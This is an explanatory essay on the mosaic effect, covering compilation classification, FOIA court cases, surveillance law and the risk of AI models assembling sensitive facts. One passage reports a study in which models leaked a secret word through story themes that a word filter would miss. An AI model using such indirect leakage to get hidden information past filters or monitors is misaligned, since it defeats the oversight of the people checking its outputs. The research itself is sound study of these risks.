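# The mosaic effect in intelligence classification and privacy law as a guide to AI data risk

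## What the mosaic effect is

The mosaic effect is the way individually harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. It worries officials who guard government secrets and lawyers who want to stop governments and companies from learning too much about private individuals. AI developers now face it too, because a language model trains on an enormous number of documents and can connect facts across them.

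In an invented example, a government laboratory is secretly building a listening device for use under Arctic ice. Three public records about the laboratory each describe routine activity, so nobody had a reason to hide them. A purchase notice lists forty cold-resistant battery packs for "project 311". A visitor log includes a university scientist's name beside the same project number. A harbour schedule lists a ship, chartered by the laboratory, that sails for an Arctic port in March. A reader who combines the three records, and also knows that the scientist has spent a career studying how sound travels beneath sea ice, can make a good guess at what the laboratory is building.

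Shalanda Young (2025), then director of the White House budget office, gave federal agencies an official definition in the memorandum *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*. It defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a dataset will compromise "a protected interest", such as privacy, national security or law enforcement, when someone combines it with other available information. The memorandum replaced the 2013 *Open Data Policy*, in which Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues put the identification of individuals first and mentioned security in a parenthesis. Under both, an agency must compare what it plans to release with public data "in any medium and from any source". This is demanding because the clerk who posts the battery notice would have to know about the harbour schedule and the scientist's publications. Young also warns that the risk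 of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data changes over time, so an agency must assess it again before each new release.

This definition concerns a dataset's marginal contribution, meaning what its release would add to the data already released. Another approach is to consider what all the data reveals together. The two approaches can give different answers about the same battery notice, because the combined data may be very revealing even if the notice adds almost nothing to it.

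### Accumulation, association and inference

Combined pieces of information can reveal more than they do separately because they add up, because they can be linked to one another, or because a knowledgeable reader can infer something new from them. Most real cases involve more than one of these mechanisms, but each calls for different precautions.

Accumulation is the simplest form. An order for forty battery packs could be for anything. But suppose the laboratory posts a notice every month, and the orders climb from forty packs in January to a hundred and fifty in December. Together, the year's notices give a total and a trend that suggests a project moving from trials to production. A clerk with a spreadsheet could see this without any special expertise. The US Atomic Energy Commission warned its staff about this in a 1959 bulletin, which Arvin Quist quotes in *Classification of Compilations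 of Information*, a handbook chapter on government secrecy. The commission was concerned about production and shipping records that each cover too small a quantity or too short a period to matter, but together disclose a significant total. The obvious precaution is to limit how many such records an outsider can collect, though it is hard to say how many are safe to release.

Two records are enough for association if something ties them to the same person or project, as the number 311 ties the scientist to the batteries here. Quist's companion chapter, *Classification of Associations of Information*, gives real examples. An ordinary part shipped to a contractor can reveal something about a secret subsystem if that subsystem is the contractor's only product, but very little if the part goes to a plant with many products. An expert's visit to a secret facility can reveal what the facility is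 working on, so visitors to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, often travelled under assumed names. Such associations reveal more when fewer innocent explanations remain. Because association depends on a link between records, removing the link may be enough protection. If the laboratory deletes the project number from the visitor log, both records can stay public at much lower risk.

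The same issue arose in November 2026, when the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed that hackers had breached an unclassified system for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from openly available material (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Even if every document in such a system were already public, the choice of documents could still link the agencies to particular subjects.

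With inference, the reader draws a conclusion that is in none of the records. No notice, log or schedule in the invented case mentions a listening device. But the batteries suit extreme cold, the ship sails north in March, when Arctic sea ice is near its yearly maximum, and the visitor's only field is sound under ice, so the laboratory probably wants to hear something under the ice. Each step in this reasoning depends on background knowledge, which is whatever the person or system combining the items already knows. The conclusion is also only probable, since the laboratory might be building a scientific instrument for tracking whales, whereas a total is as reliable as the records behind it.

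Inference is the hardest of these to guard against, because the danger depends on who is reading. Quist says that an official deciding whether to protect a fact should assume that whoever receives it is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. In support, Quist cites a 1972 appeals court ruling, *United States v. Marchetti*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene.

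### The fact and the argument

The mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people dispute its use to justify decisions. Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, drew this distinction in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), writing that governments usually offer the theory "not as description but as argument". Jaffer's examples are arguments for withholding information from the public, silencing citizens who would otherwise have a right to speak, and collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves.

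In the invented case, the laboratory might refuse to release the battery notice. This would be a mosaic argument, the claim that a harmless-looking record must stay secret because an adversary could combine it with others. The mosaic effect means only that the notice could help an adversary, which can be true even if the refusal is unjustified. To justify the refusal, the laboratory would also have to show that an adversary has, or can get, the log and the schedule, and would not reach the same conclusion without the notice. It would also have to show that the damage from release outweighs what the public loses through secrecy, which might include the chance to find out that the laboratory overpaid for its batteries.

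Outsiders also have trouble checking mosaic claims, since the laboratory can hardly explain how the pieces fit together without revealing what they show. David Pozen identified this problem in a 2005 law review note, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen called the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse. He proposed that judges examine such claims more closely.

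The same distinction applies when people use the mosaic effect to defend privacy. A month of someone's car journeys reveals far more than one journey does, but that doesn't settle whether the police need a warrant to record the month. Judge David Sentelle thought they did not. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he put the reasonable expectation of privacy in one's movements on a highway at zero and added that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". His zero refers to legal protection, not information, so this is not a denial of the mosaic effect. Someone could agree that the month is highly revealing and still hold that the law protects none of it.

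### Who uses the idea, and for what

To classify information is to mark it as a national security secret and restrict it to people with permission to see it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the basic terms for the United States. An official with "original classification authority" must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Confidential if disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Employees without that authority can still perform derivative classification, which means carrying existing markings over into new documents or applying markings from a written guide. Everything outside the three levels is unclassified, although much of it is never released to the public.

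Because of the mosaic effect, these officials have to decide when to classify a compilation, a collection of existing items, even though every item in it is unclassified. The order allows them to do so in some cases. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, has called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it leaves even more to an official's judgment than ordinary classification does.

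Courts consider the idea later, when they have a particular dispute to settle, and they do so in two kinds of cases. Under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, agencies ask judges to accept the mosaic argument as a reason for refusing a request. Under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, defendants ask judges to look at police surveillance as a whole. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, gives the standard illustration that tracking a car for three minutes might not need a warrant, while tracking it for three months might.

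The government tends to favour the mosaic theory in records cases and to resist it in surveillance cases. When the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against month-long satellite tracking of a car in 2010, it noted the parallel with the theory "often invoked by the Government" in national security cases (the passage is reproduced in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*). Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* argues that if the reasoning justifies keeping records from the public, then the government's own bulk collection of telephone records raises a serious privacy problem. The inference holds for what combined information can reveal, but it does not follow that one legal test should serve for both kinds of case, since errors harm different people in each.

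Privacy lawyers mostly want limits on whoever collects and combines data. Their central concept is identifiability, which is whether someone can tie data to a particular person, either from the data alone or by combining it with other data. Removing the scientist's name from the visitor log may do little to hide who the scientist is if the entry still gives a university, a department and a date. In Young's memorandum, the main privacy danger of the mosaic effect is that data an agency believed it had made anonymous become personal again.

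AI has made the lawyers' case more urgent. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was refusing to let the US Department of War use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed the company in a court brief the next month. ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI tools used on the government's immense datasets. Christopher Marcum, a former White House data official, told CyberScoop that one such law, which requires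 agencies to report on their data mining, "hasn't had any measurable effect on protecting against mosaic effects".

The secrecy side and the privacy side are often looking at the same data. At one recent hearing, Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-259*, senators took testimony on how adversaries use publicly available data against American defence personnel. A soldier's daily running route is a private matter for the soldier and a security matter for the base. (Financial analysts also speak of a "mosaic theory", but they mean the practice of building an investment opinion out of many small pieces of lawfully obtained information.)

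### What a language model learns and what it reads

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its training data is a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the text of these documents, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully or decline certain requests. The finished model does not store the documents as files. Its weights can reproduce some passages almost word for word, but most of what they retain is more diffuse, and deleting a document from the training data afterwards does not change them.

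A prompt, by contrast, is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It can include a question, the developer's instructions, documents the user has pasted in, and web search results. The model can use all of this in its answer, but processing it does not change the model's weights.

The Arctic records could reach a model by two routes. They might appear on three unrelated web pages in the training data, and the model might later connect them without having any of them in its context, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Or a user might paste in all three, or a search tool might fetch them. Keeping the records out of the training data blocks only the first route. On the second, the model still has background knowledge from pretraining, such as what the scientist studies and why cold-resistant batteries matter. Quist's worst-case reader, an expert in the field who knew everything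 already public, was a useful fiction for officials in the early 1990s, but a current model comes much closer to that reader than most human adversaries did.

Controlling what a model discloses from its prompt is also difficult. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but the stories' topics, settings and imagery gave it away at rates well above chance, up to 79%. When the researchers told the models to actively hide the word, the models avoided it so strongly that the avoidance was detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because the models used the same few stock jokes whatever the word was. A filter that searched for the secret word would have passed every story. This is a small-scale version of the mosaic problem, because a reader can recover the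 secret even though no single sentence contains it.

Before training a model, developers and regulators must therefore decide which documents to leave out (pretraining data filtering), even though each document may be harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with others. After training, they must decide what to do about a model that can infer a dangerous or private fact that nobody wrote down in one place.

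## When unclassified facts become classified in combination

American officials have argued for at least seventy years about whether documents that are harmless individually can be secret together. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order currently allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

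To classify a file holding the Arctic laboratory's battery notice, visitor log and harbour schedule, an official would have to identify the relationship that the file reveals, which is that an expert on sound under ice is working on something the laboratory will take north in March. That relationship would have to fall within one of the order's eight subject categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods, meet the order's usual test of damage, and not be revealed by any single record. If significant doubt remained, the order's default is to leave the file unclassified. Section 1.7(e) does not require the official to consider whether an adversary could assemble the same file from public sources, although that surely affects how much damage the file could do.

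Executive Order 13526 dates from December 2009 and was still in force in the second half of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system for the whole government, described the rules for classification as "defined by Executive Order 13526" in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

### Quist's case against secret compilations

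Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought officials should almost never need such a rule. He argued this in a 1991 report and again in the handbook chapter on compilations.

According to this argument, an official who leaves an item unclassified has decided that the government need not keep it from an adversary. The adversary can then collect and combine such items, even if the government stamps its own copy of the combination Secret. The stamp also does harm. One harm is that people lose respect for a classification system that protects information anyone could assemble.

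Quist then discusses what classifiers call the keystone principle, a US Department of Energy rule that forbids anyone to divide classified information so that all its parts, including their context, are unclassified. If a secret photograph is cut up like a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece must stay secret, or an adversary could collect them all and see the picture. A collection of truly unclassified pieces therefore cannot contain a secret. The Atomic Energy Commission had said in 1958 that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified."

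On this view, if a compilation seems to reveal a secret, someone made a mistake earlier when deciding whether to classify the pieces. The remedy is to classify the item that gives the secret away instead of the whole compilation. Quist's 1991 report adds that this should ideally happen when officials first write a programme's classification guide, the document that lists which facts are secret and at what level. The Arctic laboratory, for example, would classify the visitor log and leave the battery notice public. This is more practical than classifying only the combined file, because it also works against an adversary who never sees that file and is compiling one independently.

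The rule covers only compilations to which the compiler adds nothing of substance, such as a map of land ownership that a clerk could draw from public records or a list of the titles of a year's reports. An expert who picks the reliable measurements out of a mass of published ones, or comments on their accuracy, adds knowledge that was not in the items. Officials can classify that contribution if it is secret in itself or becomes secret when combined with the existing material.

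The two kinds of compilation can be hard to tell apart. Quist describes a 1978 case, *Halperin v. National Security Council*, in which a requester asked for the titles of the council's study and decision memoranda. The council had listed them in order, with dates, and argued that the list would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. The court let the council withhold the whole list, including the unclassified titles, but left the requester free to seek those titles in scrambled order. Quist counts the dates as added substance, which keeps the case consistent with the rule. But adding dates takes no expertise, so expertise cannot be what separates the two kinds.

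### Whether zero plus zero is zero

Quist also makes an arithmetic argument. The order ranks secrets by the damage their disclosure would do, so he scores a Confidential item at 1, a Secret item at 100 and a Top Secret item at 10,000. An unclassified item does no damage by definition, so it scores 0, and any number of zeros add up to zero. Quist's zeros measure harm, unlike Judge Sentelle's, so evidence can contradict them.

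The first difficulty is that small harms add up. An item is unclassified if nobody could reasonably expect its release to cause damage, but it may still cause a little. Suppose that each of the laboratory's monthly battery notices does 0.1 on Quist's scale. Each notice falls far short of Confidential, but a year of them comes to 1.2. Quist adds up damage in this way for Confidential items. He reasons that a hundred different ones would do as much damage as one Secret item, so in theory the collection should be Secret. The same conclusion would follow for unclassified items if their small harms were not rounded down to zero.

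The Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 bulletin on shipping records also proposed a remedy, which was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of the rest. This preserves the keystone principle, but it means keeping some records secret and others public even though nothing in their contents distinguishes them.

Inference causes a different problem. The visitor log may do no harm alone, and neither may the harbour schedule, yet the two together could do a great deal. Adding up the separate damages misses this, because the damage comes from the combination. Quist can reply by pointing to his worst-case reader. Once the log is out, the schedule is no longer harmless, and the official should withhold it. In symbols, if D(A) is the damage from releasing record A, and D(B | A) is the further damage from releasing record B when A is already public,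 then

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B | A).

If both terms on the right are exactly zero, the total is zero too. So the argument works if "zero damage" means a zero marginal contribution, and fails if it means that each item is harmless when read alone. But judging marginal contribution demands a lot of officials, because they have to know what else is being released. If two offices release A and B in the same week, each unaware of the other, both can honestly record zero damage and still give the secret away.

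The log might also be harmless for ten years, until the scientist publishes the paper that explains the visit. By then it may be impossible to recover the log. Obama's order allows an agency to reclassify information that the government has declassified and released only if the agency head approves it in writing, document by document, and the agency can recover the material without drawing undue attention to it. The government may then only be able to mark its own compilation as classified, even if that does little good while the pieces are easy to find.

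Quist admits one exception to the arithmetic in a footnote. If officials must weigh the risks of release against its benefits, the risks of several items may add up while the benefits overlap. For example, suppose that ten records each carry a risk of 1 and that releasing them gives the public a single benefit of 3, however many are released. Any one record is worth releasing, but releasing all ten brings a risk of 10 for the same benefit of 3. Quist says that his other reasons still hold, and the point about an adversary's own compilation does. But the exception is larger than it seems, because officials who weigh risks against benefits will release many items whose risk is small but not zero.

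Quist's argument from the government's control of information is weaker. The order in force when he wrote, like the present one, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and any one of the three is enough. Quist argues that unclassified items fail this requirement because nobody keeps them locked up. But the laboratory produced the battery notice, so the notice meets the requirement no matter who has a copy.

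### The missile silo puzzle

Anyone who wants to classify compilations has to say how large they must be. In a 1982 article that Quist cites, E. Smith imagined a guide under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Such a guide would leave unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, is classified.

Some real guides on communications security have had the same gap. They treated a single inventory report as unclassified and a "substantially complete" list of a facility's materials as classified, but did not define whether "substantially complete" meant 75% or 99% of the materials. Employees who applied these guides had to choose a figure. Quist points out that this amounts to an original classification decision, which most employees have no authority to make.

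The keystone principle does not help much here. It requires at least one silo location to be secret, but an adversary who can collect the other 499 has nearly everything needed to plan an attack. If officials hide half of the locations instead, they will have to explain why silo 250 is public and silo 251 is not.

A better approach is to ask what an enemy could learn from the full list. If the harm depends on how many silos an enemy can target, each extra location makes the list slightly more harmful, and there is no natural cutoff. An official can still set one, as legislators do with speed limits. A limit of 50 silos would be clear, but officials would have to count what each reader already holds, because two lists of 40 different silos make 80. Quist found the same flaw in the idea of treating a hundred Confidential items as Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could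 read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then know something Secret without having broken any rule. He concluded that the idea was sound in theory but probably unworkable.

The harm might instead come from the list's completeness. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, which Quist quotes, allows officials to classify the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose. A reader of a list marked as the entire force learns that there are no other silos, which none of the 500 entries shows on its own. Someone who has collected 499 locations without that assurance cannot tell whether one or fifty are missing. Completeness fits section 1.7(e) fairly well, since it is a fact about how the list relates to the force. A growing total is harder to call an "association or relationship", so the order's wording suits association and inference better than accumulation.

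### Compilations that take years to make

Secrecy can be worthwhile even when an adversary could get the same information independently, because doing so would take people and money. Quist therefore considers an exception for compilations that took substantial effort to produce, provided that an adversary would need about the same effort. For a figure, he cites the guideline of 15 person-years that Manhattan Project officials had when considering what to declassify.

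He rejects the exception. Officials do classify some scientific data merely to make others repeat the work, but that work takes expertise, while these compilations take only patience. He adds that most American courts did not grant copyright for labour alone, and that trade secret law did not protect a new arrangement of public information just because it took effort to make. The legal comparison is not very convincing, because whether labour deserves a reward is a separate question from whether having to do it would slow down an enemy.

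A stronger objection is that cheap computing greatly reduces the effort of compiling records. In fifteen person-years, or about 30,000 working hours, clerks who need five minutes to find and copy each record could collect 360,000 records. A program collecting one record a second would finish in 100 hours. Because the proposed exception depends on the adversary's effort, it would stop covering such a compilation as soon as the adversary had the program, even though the rule's wording had not changed.

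Compiling records would still take some effort, because those that exist only on paper take time to obtain and false ones take time to weed out. The need for expert judgment is less of an obstacle than it was in 1991, since a language model can also select sources and comment on their reliability. An adversary's software cannot supply the government's confirmation that the result is right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance also lets officials classify the fact that a compilation represents an official evaluation. An effort test might therefore still protect a compilation for a while, but it would now give little reason to classify most collections of digital records.

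### Two court cases

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter used the Freedom of Information Act to request the Army's ratings of all 168 major combat units in four resource areas. An Army regulation stated that these ratings were unclassified for a single unit. The Army replied that the regulation meant only the raw data behind the ratings, and that, in any case, compiling the full set made it more sensitive. The trial court ordered release, observing that different people could each request the ratings for one unit. The Army said in an affidavit that officials would soon have noticed such requests and refused them, but the court was not persuaded.

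The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order. It deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation and accepted three generals' affidavits that the Army had always considered the ratings classified. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) summarises the ruling as allowing an agency to protect a sensitive compilation whose parts were not necessarily classified. Quist found the "added factor" unconvincing because a reader could deduce from the ratings themselves the combat potential that the generals wanted to hide. That objection would carry less weight under the present order, where the only test is whether the individual items reveal the secret.

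Immediately after refusing the reporter, the Army also changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle requires. This closed the gap that the trial court had noticed.

*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned the Technical Abstract Bulletins, in which the department catalogued research reports. The department classified the bulletins because it believed the entries together revealed the direction of defence research. In an earlier dispute over the bulletins' indexes, a court ordered the department in 1976 to release every unclassified entry but did not decide whether the compilation was properly classified. This time the trial court ruled for the department without a full trial. The appeals court accepted that a compilation could be classified, but it set the judgment aside and sent the case back for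 more facts, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that anyone could read in a public library.

That question about marginal contribution is the right one to ask, but it seems to have made no difference to the outcome. By the time the case returned to the trial court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The committee argued that this proved the sensitive parts could be separated, and asked for the rest of the old bulletins. The court refused without filing a written opinion, and Quist learned the result from the committee's lawyer.

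### Military rules since January 2025

The Defense Department has long classified compilations of unclassified facts, despite objections. In 1956 a committee of four retired senior officers and a former assistant secretary of defence, C. A. Coolidge, cited the practice as an example of an "attempt to do the impossible". Quist suspected that it arose partly from how the department marks documents. Staff classify each paragraph separately, so they can miss connections between paragraphs until they see the whole document, and they then correct the mistake by classifying the compilation. He admitted that this explanation was oversimplified.

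On 17 January 2025, the Department of Defense replaced the passages on original classification in its *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) with a separate manual, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Only an official with original classification authority can decide that a compilation is classified. The official must record the decision in the programme's guide, clearly enough for employees to know what is classified, at what level and for how long. A guide that relied on the phrase "substantially complete" would not meet that standard.

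The manual tells these officials not to classify data merely because a lot of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage. The compilation must reveal something that the separate parts do not. Officials should also check whether someone else has already classified the same compilation. Unlike Quist, the department lets items at one level become classified at a higher level in combination, but it does not use his numerical scale.

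Some of the manual's advice still comes close to his position. Before classifying information, officials should ask how it connects with what is already public, and whether classification can protect it effectively and for how long. They should also ask whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", but the manual gives no method for answering that question. It also allows officials to restrict access to an unclassified guide, because many harmless entries can together point to critical information.

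Eleven days later the Army issued a procedure for people who combine data in the course of ordinary work. The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) applies when staff join two data products, build a new system or do anything else that raises a concern about aggregation. The office that is combining the data leads the review, which has six steps:

1. List the datasets, their intended uses, the risks and everyone with a stake in them.
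2. Rank the risks and check that the intended use is an authorised one.
3. Decide how sensitive the combined data is and set a baseline of protections.
4. Check the planned uses against that baseline and draw up a data protection agreement, which must cover aggregation concerns and possible release to outsiders.
5. Apply the protections for as long as the data exists.
6. Monitor the protections and certify every year that they work, returning to the first step if they do not.

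During the first step, the office must also tell the relevant classification authority when a guide may need changing. The office cannot classify the compilation itself. If participants disagree about how sensitive the data is, the question goes up to the Army Data Board or another Army-wide body that deals with protecting capabilities.

When a dataset turns out to be sensitive in combination, staff can usually go on using it under tighter access controls and the terms of the agreement. The dataset does not automatically become secret, and nobody has to delete it. If the classification authority decides to classify it, the usual requirements apply, including a stated reason and a date for declassification.

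This framework is more practical than a choice between secret and public, and it brings in privacy and operations security staff who might spot a connection that the data's owners would miss. It also has weak points. The office that wants the combined data is in charge of judging the risk. A system owner can comply by certifying each year that the system has a current security authorisation, that the authorisation process considered the aims of all six steps, and that controls are in place. The framework governs what the Army combines, so it does little about an outsider who combines records the Army has already released.

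Federal guidance on AI tools leaves a related gap. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that agencies must still safeguard) into AI systems connected to the internet or otherwise outside approved environments. ISOO acknowledges that agencies will want to use AI to process their information at scale, but it gives no separate instruction for a batch of ordinary unclassified documents that nobody has reviewed together.

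The Pentagon plans to use AI in classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on an October memorandum that orders a small trial, within six months, of a system the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Lawrence notes that faster declassification could also help an adversary work out secrets from the released pieces. But the system might help officials compare a new item with every existing guide, which Quist's approach requires and nobody could do by hand. It would need strong protection, because it would bring together guides that the department already restricts for what their entries reveal in combination.

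## The mosaic argument for refusing to release government records

An agency that withholds a record because of what it could reveal when combined with others may have to justify that decision to a judge. In the United States, such cases usually begin with a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

Requesters do not have to explain why they want the records. The agency must release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any parts it can separate out that are not exempt. Exemption 1 covers "properly classified" national security information, including any compilation that an official has validly classified under section 1.7(e). If the requester sues, the agency must prove that the exemption applies, usually with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, an itemised list of what it withheld and why.

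Congress meant judges to check these reasons for themselves. According to Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges could not question a classification decision, and Congress responded the next year by requiring them to decide the matter afresh. President Ford vetoed the bill and proposed that judges uphold any classification with a reasonable basis. Congress overrode the veto. But the legislators who settled the final text also wrote that they expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement, and Schulhofer writes that most courts have gradually returned to roughly the test Ford wanted.

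### What courts have let agencies withhold

The best-known passage on the mosaic argument comes from *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a proposed book rather than a request for records. Victor Marchetti, who left the CIA in 1969 after almost fourteen years, planned to write about his own experiences. A federal appeals court held that his secrecy agreement obliged him to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. The CIA could veto only classified information that was not already public. The court said that suppressing unclassified information would violate the First Amendment.

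The passage Quist quotes, on facts that seem trivial to the uninformed, gave a practical reason for judges to stay out of classification decisions. It concerns who should decide what is classified, so it does not support suppressing a fact that officials have left unclassified. Judge Craven, one of the three on the panel, favored less deference to officials. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable but let a challenger try to prove otherwise. Marchetti's book appeared in 1974 with passages missing, the first publication that the US government had censored in advance, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

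The word "mosaic" appears in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the alleged interception of their international messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) refused to say whether it had acquired any of the messages. It relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit and is stronger than any exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

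The judges explained that the answers could reveal which communication circuits the NSA was monitoring. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs would know which circuits each message had used, and could compare the messages the agency had acquired with those it had missed. The judges wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair.

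Two years later the same court used similar reasoning in *Halperin v. CIA*, a case about a request for records showing how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the court acknowledged that this information had no apparent way to endanger national security. It still let the CIA withhold the figures, comparing them to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle that might help to identify a covert transaction "when combined with other small leads".

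The Supreme Court took up the subject in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into brainwashing and interrogation. Two requesters wanted the grant proposals, the contracts, and the names of the researchers and institutions involved. The CIA released the proposals and contracts. It asked the 80 institutions for permission to name them, and 59 agreed, according to an earlier appeals ruling, *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all 185 researchers.

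The CIA relied on Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, rather than Exemption 1. The National Security Act of 1947 made the agency's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods", and the Supreme Court held that the researchers were such sources. The director could also withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the researchers. The association is straightforward, since someone who has a proposal with the names removed and learns which university it came from may need only to find out who was studying that subject there. The court added that even the CIA's subscription to an obscure but public journal might be worth hiding, because it would reveal what interested the agency.

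After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department detained more than 700 people and refused to identify them. Public interest groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, the dates of arrest and the reasons for detention. In 2002, a trial judge ordered the department to release both sets of names but allowed it to keep dates and locations secret, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Detainees' names must be disclosed under federal FOI Act* (2002).

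The D.C. Circuit reversed the order by two votes to one in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), and everything stayed secret. The government had argued that a full list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation, including which of their members it had missed. The court applied an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings, as Fox News reported in *Court*, so the government did not have to show that the names were classified. Judge David Tatel dissented. He accepted that some names might be legitimate secrets but wanted a specific reason for each detainee or category of detainee, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Court Allows Secret Arrests* (2003). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2004.

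### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the mosaic argument needs these premises:

1. Adversaries collect released information and combine it.
2. This record would help them.
3. They could not get what it adds from somewhere else.
4. The harm would outweigh the public's interest in seeing the record.
5. The agency can judge all of this better than a court can.

A judge who starts by accepting the last premise has little reason to examine the others. This is roughly what happened in the detainee case.

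Hardly anyone disputes that adversaries combine pieces of information. General Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's immediate predecessor, told Congress in 1947 that roughly 80% of intelligence should come from open sources such as newspapers, technical surveys and radio broadcasts. But this doesn't show that anyone is collecting a particular kind of record, such as the CIA's legal bills. An agency can fairly answer that it has no way of finding out, since requesters need not give their reasons and a foreign service could use an intermediary. That answer is good enough for a current weapons programme but much weaker for the CIA's total budget for 1947, which a court in 2005 allowed the agency to keep secret and which Schulhofer lists among the most far-fetched mosaic claims.

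An agency can argue that almost any record would help an adversary, because almost any fact could help somebody. Schulhofer describes an appeals ruling that let the CIA withhold all the information it had collected from public sources, because whoever picked out the harmless items might miss a clue that a foreign service would catch. By that reasoning, an official who sees no danger in a record still has no grounds for releasing it.

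Agencies reply that they cannot explain what the combined records would show without revealing it. This is a reason to keep the explanation out of the public file, but a judge can still read it in private. Agencies can also sometimes say more in public than they admit. The account in *Halkin* of how an adversary would find the monitored circuits is quite specific but names no circuit. The phrase "other small leads" in *Halperin* is much vaguer.

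The mosaic argument depends on adversaries being unable to get the withheld information elsewhere. By the time of *Halkin*, a Senate committee had described one of the NSA's two interception programmes at length, including how telegraph companies had supplied copies of nearly all telegrams entering or leaving the country. In another lawsuit, the government had admitted acquiring six of one man's messages. The trial judge in *Halkin*, who had heard the NSA's secret evidence, concluded that confirming further interceptions under that programme would do no harm. The appeals court overruled him. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief".

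The agency's best answer is that official confirmation is new information. Knowing that a list is complete is also new information, a point made in the guidance on classifying compilations. A detainee could tell a reporter about one arrest, but only the government could confirm that its list contained everyone it had detained. This is a good reason to withhold the whole list but a much weaker one for withholding every individual name. Tatel's request for reasons by category would have separated the case for withholding the list from the case for withholding the names.

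**The harm outweighs the public's interest.** Under Exemption 1, the judge decides whether the record is properly classified, not whether the harm of releasing it outweighs the public's interest. Any weighing is left to the agency, which may have its own conduct to hide. In the month of the detainee ruling, the Justice Department's inspector general reported "significant problems" with the detentions, including possible abuse, according to The Nation's *Anonymous Detentions Ruled Legal*. The government can reply that Congress weighed harm against public interest when it wrote the exemptions. It can also point out that a court can release a wrongly withheld record later, but nobody can take back a record that an adversary has read.

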